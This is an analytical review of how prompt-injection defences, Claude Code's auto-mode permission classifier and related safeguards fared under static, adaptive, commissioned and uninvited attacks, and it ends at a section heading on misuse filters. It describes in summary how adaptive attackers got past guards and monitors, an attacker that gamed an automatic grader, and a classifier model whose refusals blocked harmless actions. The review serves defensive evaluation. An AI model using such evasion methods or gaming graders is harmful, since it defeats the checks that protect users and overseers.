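The table gives the AgentDojo results of the automated search on 80 scenarios. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the Meta-SecAlign row and the GPT-5 Mini column. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
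|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% (1% on Meta-SecAlign's model) | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% (4% on Meta-SecAlign's model) | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% (builders), 5% (retesters) | 96% | not applicable | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
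| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better on their own benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues say in their summary that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching to above 95%, from as low as 1% for static attacks. This is true but somewhat flatters the two defences, because the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign's model, which let through only 5% of static attacks by itself. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so it gave hardly any protection even before the adaptive attacks. PIGuard and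 MELON better show how static tests can mislead, because both stopped every static attack on Gemini and then failed most of the time against adaptive ones. Against MELON on a Llama model, the adaptive search reached a 76% success rate without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it.

Every static attack on GPT-5 Mini failed, with or without a defence. A company that put any of these guards in front of GPT-5 Mini and ran the static test would have measured a perfect score and could easily have credited the guard. Running the same test without the guard would have shown that the attacks failed anyway.

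The defences did best on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47% and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Over 80 scenarios, these drops are too large to be chance. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

PIGuard also slowed attacks on Gemini, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 13 for the undefended model to 46. But PIGuard and Protect AI's detector each nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues write that all the guards substantially reduced usefulness, though their figures show a loss of only two percentage points for Prompt Guard on Gemini, probably because it flagged so little. It also barely lowered the static rate.

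On 29 scenarios that both the human contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An owner who hires one good attacker therefore probably won't match the contestants' combined result.

Success rates per submission were far lower and are hard to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. A guard that only blocks content can hardly help an attacker, so the difference must come from who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried. With a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON may have caused that drop, but the comparison rests on a single pair of tasks, and differences in who attempted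 them and how hard they tried could also explain it.

### Why honest builders reported almost nothing

The original static results seem to have been accurate for the attacks they covered. The retesters' static rate for Meta-SecAlign was close to the builders' own, and they confirmed that the model completed more ordinary tasks than the Llama model it came from (73% against 57%). But the builders, or their readers, mistook resistance to a known list of attacks for resistance to attackers, who can try attacks that aren't on the list.

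Attacks are often specific to their target, which is one reason a list of them is a poor substitute. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, then replayed the successful attack sequences. These worked again in 67% of trials on the original target, but in only 12% on the other models. A list of attacks that worked on last year's models will therefore mostly fail on a new one, whatever defence its owner has added.

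An adaptive attacker also gets more tries. The static column in the table counts one ready-made attack per scenario, while the adaptive column counts a scenario as lost if any of up to 800 queries succeeded, so some of the gap would appear even if the attacker learned nothing. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of learning by giving two attackers the same limit of 15 tries. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, and the attacker that couldn't see them won none.

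In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, which ran 945 contests, the attack success rate after one round was between 0% and 1%, depending on the defending model. After all 15 rounds it was 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. The size of this gap is partly due to the benchmark's design, because the researchers had revised their scenarios to favour attacks that can emerge over several rounds. The defending model also had no record of earlier attempts. In a separate test, giving it that record cut the attack success rate from 57% to 31%. Even so, a builder who stopped after one round would have reported that all three models were almost perfectly safe.

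Some builders of the twelve defences went beyond fixed lists. According to Nasr and colleagues, they typically took an automated attack from earlier work and ran it unchanged with little computing power. But the number of queries can't have been the main problem. One standard attack queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to tune a short piece of text. When the search attack succeeded, it typically needed a few dozen queries, though each involved a large reasoning model. The earlier tests mostly lacked an attacker that could look at a refusal, work out what had caused it and try something else.

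Automatic graders add to the problem. During the retest, one attacker learned to get high scores from the grading program without achieving anything that would matter in practice. If nobody checks, this makes a defence look weaker than it is. It can also make a defence look stronger, because the attacker uses up its attempts on raising the score instead of breaking the defence. The retesters had people to catch such cases, which a small academic group might not.

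### Earlier retests

Much the same happened with image classifiers. Changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry. Many groups published defences against this. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images, and in 2018 they and Anish Athalye showed that a common kind of defence gave a false sense of security because it stopped only the standard attacks.

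By 2020 most people in the field accepted that a defence needed adaptive testing, and builders had begun to do it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented 13 recent defences from leading conferences, even though the builders had tried adaptive attacks. This is the most troubling precedent for in-house testing, because these builders knew the right method and were free to use it. A builder who has run out of ideas for attacking a defence may have the same blind spots as when designing it.

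The 2020 team also wrote to the builders to discuss the defences and verify the attacks, a step that a reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) praised. Checking with the builders protects against testing a badly configured copy of their defence. Nasr and colleagues mention contacting the companies whose models they used in the contest, but they don't mention contacting the defences' builders.

The first retest of this kind for prompt injection defences came in March 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) set up eight defences on agents running two small open models and attacked each defence with a method designed for it. All eight let through more than half of the attacks. The Protect AI detector, which Nasr and colleagues retested seven months later, flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted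 ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

Zhan and colleagues also separated the effect of adapting an attack to a defence from the effect of using a stronger attack. A filter that blocks text reading like gibberish let through 24% of optimized attacks when the optimization did not account for the filter, and 76% when it did. The study used only 100 test cases, gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and did not measure how often the defences disrupted harmless work. Few outsiders have such full access to a company's system, so the rates are closer to a worst case than to what a company should expect.

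The pattern extends to other safeguards. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences meant to stop people from removing a model's safety training, and found that their builders had mostly tested them against fixed attacks not adapted to the defence.

### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques rather than sampling at random, so their results don't show that 90% of all defences would fail. They also warn that their rates do not rank the defences, since the benchmarks and attacks differed. For example, RPO's 98% and Model Armor's 90% don't show that RPO is worse, because the first figure is for jailbreaks and the second is for prompt injections.

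When attacking the guards, the search could see each guard's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. An outside attacker might not have this information, because a company can keep it private. But the contestants had much less information and still beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plentiful computing power, as is usual in security research, but many attacks needed little. Attacks on Spotlighting with Gemini, for example, succeeded after a median of 14 queries.

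Most of the retesters work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have their own safeguards and could benefit from a finding that other people's defences are weak. It is some reassurance that the retesters also targeted Google's own Model Armor, and that two of them broke defences they had helped create. Chawin Sitawarin is an author of StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote up Prompt Sandwiching.

The retesters left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material, such as CaMeL, which five of the fourteen retesters helped write. Their technical reason is sound. If an injection can't alter the plan, the attack is bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so the test would reveal little. They also acknowledge that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But their own preferred kind of defence was never put through the test that the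 others failed, and someone who had no part in CaMeL should design scenarios in which it could fail.

Later experiments with other attacks have produced much lower attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested six kinds of attack on a small Qwen model. On average, the attacks succeeded 32% of the time without a defence, 34% with PIGuard, 28% with Spotlighting, 21% with MELON and 16% with Prompt Sandwiching. These averages understate the danger, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best, and the best one succeeded about half the time against both PIGuard and Spotlighting. Still, Prompt Sandwiching halved the average rate, which is evidence that it offers some protection.

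*AutoDojo* (2026) also tested PIGuard on a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, where static attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a guard. With PIGuard, static attacks never succeeded and generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, compared with 71% on Gemini. Either the model or a weaker attack could explain the difference. PIGuard disrupted ordinary tasks no less than before, reducing the share completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

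Nasr and colleagues accept that a guard is easy to add and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they don't advise abandoning guards. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 143,745 queries in tests that covered 37 real applications. They found that simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones, and that the real applications were more vulnerable than the systems researchers usually test. A company whose product is vulnerable to simple attacks would benefit from a guard that stops only those, provided the company doesn't assume that the guard also protects against a determined attacker.

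### A defence that held in a small retest

Progent is a safeguard outside the model that checks every tool the agent tries to use against a set of rules. Its weak point is that a language model writes some of the rules and updates them during the task. In *Progent* (2025), the system cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. Its builders also attacked the rule-writing model themselves and reported success rates between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%.

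In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues repeated this in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule-writer. They ran everything three times, and on average static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at the rule-writing model, which succeeded 2.6% of the time.

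The averages include a set of office tasks on which no attack worked, even without Progent. Without those tasks, the three rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%, so the reduction is still roughly sixfold. But the test covered only eight user tasks in each of three areas. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack (27%, down from 45%) and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

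The adaptive attack did worse than a ready-made one, which is a warning sign. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the request to fool the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to follow it, and they say the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Their attack was a single template, written in advance with Progent in mind, that did not learn from failures. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker that could not learn from failures had no success. Progent's testers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, so they had some reason to be content with the result. Unlike most of the twelve defences, Progent has survived an attack by people who understood it, but nobody has yet attacked it the way Nasr and colleagues attacked the others.

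Developers of competing systems have also rerun Progent against static attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 24 successful attacks in 629 cases (3.8%), and *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports none when people wrote the rules by hand. Rivals have no reason to flatter Progent, so its static results look solid. *SecureClaw* also reports no successful attacks against CaMeL in the same 629 cases. By the 3/n rule, that puts the upper limit on the success rate of such attacks near 0.5%. However, CaMeL completed only 30% of ordinary tasks in that set-up, compared with 61% for Progent.

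### How builders have responded

None of the builders seems to have published a rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply is *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) from Meta, which makes Prompt Guard. It appeared three weeks after the retest and does not mention it, but it calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". It advises that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. Meta still recommends Prompt Guard as a complement to this rule, which is reasonable given that a patient attacker can get past the guard.

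Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", welcomed both documents in *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025). He doubts that reliable defences will arrive soon, and he calls static examples an almost useless way to evaluate the current ones. That assessment of static examples goes slightly too far, since they can still expose a defence that fails even against old attacks, as Spotlighting did on Gemini.

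Some builders now run adaptive attacks before they publish. *SpanGuard* (2026) follows the method of Nasr and colleagues and reports that its defence remains highly resistant. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) is more informative because it includes failures. Attacks on private data succeeded 43.3% of the time without the guard and 8.3% with it, after the attacker had adapted to the finished guard. For attacks that tamper with an agent's specification, the success rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. Such results can help a buyer decide where the guard needs help. These attacks still came from the builders, as they did for the 13 image defences in 2020, and an outsider might find other attacks.

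## Claude Code's auto mode under internal, commissioned and uninvited tests

The builders of the twelve defences mostly published one round of tests each. Anthropic has published several for auto mode, the permission check in its coding agent Claude Code, and outsiders have run more. Reported failure rates ranged from 0% to 81% between March and October 2026. Most of that spread depends on who chose the cases and what they counted as a failure.

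### How auto mode decides

Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs most commands or edits most files. By Anthropic's count, users approved 93% of these requests in March and 97% in August. Users who tire of these requests can switch them off, which leaves no protection. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, but they have to configure the sandbox for each new tool. In auto mode, a second model answers the requests in the user's place.

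Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains which actions this second model checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers normally keep a history of those files and can review the changes later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

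The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides whether the action is blocked. The agent gets the reason for a block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the output of earlier actions, because that output could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans it and warns the agent about suspected injections. Withholding this information protects the classifier but also deprives it of relevant facts. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job"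 and the agent cancels job 4127, the classifier can't tell whose job that is.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to prevent accidents, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted or mistakes a shared system for a test copy. Anthropic expects the same check to help when an attacker has hijacked the agent. But accidents and attacks are different problems, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

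### A 17% miss rate on 52 actions

In March, Anthropic reported results on three sets of cases, all of which it had collected or generated itself.

| Cases | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
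| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and was right to emphasize it over the 5.7%, because it is based on 52 actions that really happened. Anthropic published this figure even though it reflects poorly on a new feature.

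The 17% miss rate is uncertain. It means about 9 misses in 52 actions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should get, so the miss rate is probably somewhat lower than it would be on new cases.

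In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

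Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action. Anthropic said it had built auto mode for the first group, and for tasks where careful checking wasn't worth the trouble.

### An 81% miss rate on vague requests

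Ten days later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left something else unspecified, such as exactly which items the agent could act on. Running this benchmark, AmPermBench, produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with a reference answer.

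Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the expected command for deleting old files wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the project's records, and the miss rate for these tasks was 92.9%. Anthropic's argument that users can review such edits later is reasonable for source code. It is weaker when a file controls something outside the project, because the change may have taken effect by the time the user looks.

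The classifier blocked 29.7% of the actions that went too far and 31.9% of those that were fine, among the 160 that reached it. Blocking three in ten actions at random would have worked about as well.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workload is fundamentally different. That is a fair reading of the two numbers. Every request in AmPermBench is deliberately vague, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in normal use, where many requests are clear. A company whose staff often give an agent vague instructions about shared systems should still take the 81% seriously.

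### 1,053 paid testers

On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from the following week. The change has since spread. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in a popular code editor unless other settings apply. Auto mode now reaches many people who had been approving actions themselves, including some for whom Anthropic had thought it arguably a regression. The August article therefore had to show that auto mode does better than users who approve actions themselves.

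The main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

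Anthropic reported that the testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, which leaves 137 that both blocked.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

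A gap of 800 to 6 can't be chance. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6% of the total, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

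The experiment shows that auto mode clearly beats a person who has stopped reading, but it is weaker evidence about other people. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that the environment was safe. Anthropic points out that real users approve 97% of requests, but that figure doesn't show how many dangerous commands they let through. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so a careful reader would approve most of them too.

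The choice of commands probably also favoured auto mode. Anthropic said in March that the classifier's usual mistake is to see consent where there is none, and a swapped-in command comes with little that could be mistaken for consent. Auto mode's 11% miss rate therefore doesn't show an improvement on the 17% from March. The article also gives no figures for how often either side blocked harmless commands.

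Above all, no tester was the person whose wishes the agent was supposed to follow. A developer who says "cancel my job" knows which job is theirs, even when they aren't paying much attention. Willison (2026) seems to read the experiment correctly in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepting that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions but noting that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

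Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session for how bad any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An advantage of this comparison is that it uses real work, but users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic had advised them in March to keep reviewing high-stakes systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have contained riskier work. If the monitoring flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would also lower auto mode's rate.

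### Apollo's retest after a repair

For the same article, Anthropic invited Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test whether the classifier would catch a dangerous action in a realistic setting. It then gave Anthropic advice and a set of the attacks that had worked.

Anthropic repaired the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the repaired version on a held-out set that Anthropic never received. It caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

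The held-out set makes this better evidence than a developer's test of its own fix usually is. The 7% also includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, but this probably doesn't distort it much. If the miss rate on the held-out attacks also started at 12%, halving it and adding 2% of the other 88% gives a new miss rate of just under 8%.

But Apollo ran the same held-out attacks before and after the repair, so it must have written them before the repaired classifier existed. This was therefore a static test of the new version, and an adaptive attack might have got through more often. The article also doesn't report whether the repaired classifier blocked more harmless actions. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

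### Trajectory Labs and the comparison with Codex

According to the August article, Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and OpenAI's rival agent Codex against prompt injection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode similar to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox.

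Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios and did not share them with Anthropic. A successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Each agent faced 720 attempts, ten per scenario.

| Models | Attack success rate with no permission check | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
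| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attack succeeded in 720 attempts, so the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the true success rate at 3/720, or 0.4%. That is a fair limit for repeats of these 72 attacks. But the rule assumes independent attempts, and the ten runs of each scenario are much the same attack. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of 3/72, or 4.2%, which is the better figure for other attacks of the same kind.

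The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The guards likewise had nothing to stop when Nasr and colleagues ran static attacks on GPT-5 Mini. Codex's reviewer had many more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded from 137 to 42. The test is therefore better evidence for the benefit of OpenAI's reviewer than of Anthropic's, although it suggests that Claude Code was the safer agent in July 2026.

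How strongly the comparison favours Claude Code depends on how the 42 successes were spread over the scenarios, which the article doesn't report. With ten runs per scenario, they must have come from at least five. If they came from exactly five, the comparison is five scenarios against none, and two equally vulnerable agents would produce a gap that one-sided about 6% of the time. If they came from 20 or 30, chance can be ruled out.

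The conditions weren't quite equal either. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. This could have made the test harder for the new Claude models, if they share weaknesses with the old one, or easier, if Anthropic had since trained those weaknesses away. The attacks were strong enough that nearly a fifth worked on unprotected Codex, but nobody adapted them to Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, attacks that had beaten one model usually failed when replayed on another. All the rates are therefore probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

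GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models ran at "high", a difference that may have helped or hurt Codex. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser product. For this reason, Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than a complete product. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer about a week before the article appeared.

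Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these limits and for letting an outside firm keep the scenarios secret, but it paid the firm and published the results itself. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, some weeks before the article, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison wanted more independent confirmation first.

### An attack that nobody commissioned

Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's program while handling an apparently routine request. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that two versions worked three times out of five and the third four times.

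With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 15% to 95%, and four with 28% to 99%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. They also cover only the finished attack, not whatever failed while Rehberger was developing it. But even 15% is far above the limits from Trajectory Labs' test, so the small sample can't explain the difference.

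The kind of attack can explain why the results differ. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated Rehberger's attack as a prompt injection, then added a correction after a reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. Trajectory Labs tested only prompt injections, so its result of zero can be accurate even if Rehberger's attack works. The distinction matters less to users, because a stranger's program runs on their computer either way.

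In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A false positive is normally an inconvenience, because the agent can look for another way to do its work, but in these runs it protected the attacker. None of Anthropic's published false positive rates separates blocks like these from blocks of routine commands.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier that doesn't guarantee security. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and said that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access. Crosley agrees with this view of auto mode. OpenAI's documentation similarly describes the company's own reviewer as "not a deterministic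 security guarantee".

Anthropic is right that a classifier that judges one action at a time will struggle with a chain of steps that each look harmless. The August article also said that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But it reported in its headline results that no attack had succeeded, and Anthropic was turning the feature on for people who had never asked for it. Many of them won't have a sandbox, and part of auto mode's appeal was avoiding the work of setting one up.

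### A competitor's comparison

In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues compared auto mode with their own system, Caper. Auto mode's classifier judges a command by its text. Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed, and gives that record to a model that decides whether to keep the result. The difference matters because the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file it calls.

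The researchers used two benchmarks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext, the second of which they built themselves. SABER has 682 tasks in which doing the obvious thing causes harm, such as leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damages a file, each paired with a harmless task that uses the same request and command.

| Approval system inside Claude Code | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
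|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues designed the YoloFS-Ext tasks around what Caper can observe and auto mode can't. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of their harmless counterparts, as expected when the two commands are identical. The benchmark demonstrates a blind spot, and Rehberger's attack suggests that similar blind spots matter in practice. The benchmark doesn't measure how common such tools are. On SABER, which other researchers wrote, Caper's lead is much smaller.

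A bigger problem is that Wu and colleagues didn't test quite the same auto mode that customers use. They ran Anthropic's official program with its own rules and instructions, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The comparison with Caper is fair because both systems used the same models, but 14.8% and 62.7% aren't estimates of how often Claude Code causes harm when it runs on Claude.

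Caper can undo changes to files but cannot recall a message that has already left the computer, so the researchers cut off network access during the tests. They ran each task once and did not test an attacker who adapts to Caper. An attacker who knew about the trial run could write a program that behaves well until the run ends. The researchers acknowledge this, but nobody outside the team seems to have tried such an attack.

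### Where the figures conflict

The gap between 17% and 81% has a better explanation than a difference in workload. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) returned to AmPermBench in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They report that the original study used labels from a language model, which they replaced with reference answers that a program could check. They also counted only actions that reached a permission checker, so the figure to compare with theirs is 70.3%, not 81.0%.

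| Agent | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's miss rate looks lower than in April, but 24 actions are too few to be sure. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24, the checker missed 10 one time and 16 another. Codex missed far more than Claude Code but also blocked far fewer permitted actions, so its checker may simply be more lenient. The researchers could not show that any of the three checkers blocked forbidden actions more often than permitted ones.

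Yang and colleagues then found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions were forbidden by a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checker had no access to it. For example, a request might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own. When they added the missing rule to each request, the share of forbidden actions that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%.

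Using a stronger model did not make the rule unnecessary. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed only 1 of the 24 actions, but only because Opus refused to answer at the second stage and the program treats a refusal as a block. It also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23. When the researchers tested nine models with a common procedure, the miss rate without the rules varied from 29% to 87%. This variation is another reason not to apply Wu and colleagues' figures for auto mode to Claude.

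AmPermBench measures the user's request at least as much as the classifier, so its miss rates don't refute Anthropic's 17%, but they do conflict with Anthropic's description of the product. In its March article, Anthropic gave "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as vague requests after which auto mode would block a deletion or cancellation that the agent had worked out for itself. Anthropic also said that whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Branch clean-up and job cancellation are two of AmPermBench's four kinds of task. A classifier that reliably followed that principle would have blocked most of the actions that auto mode approved, though it would also have blocked many that the user wanted.

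Anthropic reported a rate of wrongly blocked actions of 0.4% for its own employees in March, while Yang and colleagues found about 12% on banking and chat tasks from AgentDojo. Different workloads can't easily explain a gap this large, although a coding tool's rules may fit the AgentDojo tasks badly. A customer whose work doesn't resemble Anthropic's should expect more interruptions than the published rate implies.

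Anthropic's broadest claim, that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure, holds only for the kind of manual review Anthropic measured. No published test compares auto mode with attentive developers working on their own projects, the group Anthropic singled out in March as one that might be worse off after switching. AmPermBench suggests these developers would do well, because they know the rules that the checker lacked.

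They could also write those rules into their requests. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks this way, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action, so the checkers had nothing to catch. But the researchers took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. Nobody has tested how well auto mode works with the rules a busy developer would write.

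## Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse filters under bounty hunters and government testers

Auto mode protects developers from their own agent. Anthropic and OpenAI also run filters meant to keep users from harming other people, for example by blocking help with biological and chemical weapons. Both companies have let government testers attack these filters, and Anthropic has also paid members of the public to try. Anthropic's announcements mostly report that nobody found a "universal jailbreak", so how much these tests show depends largely on what that term covers.

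### Filters trained from written rules

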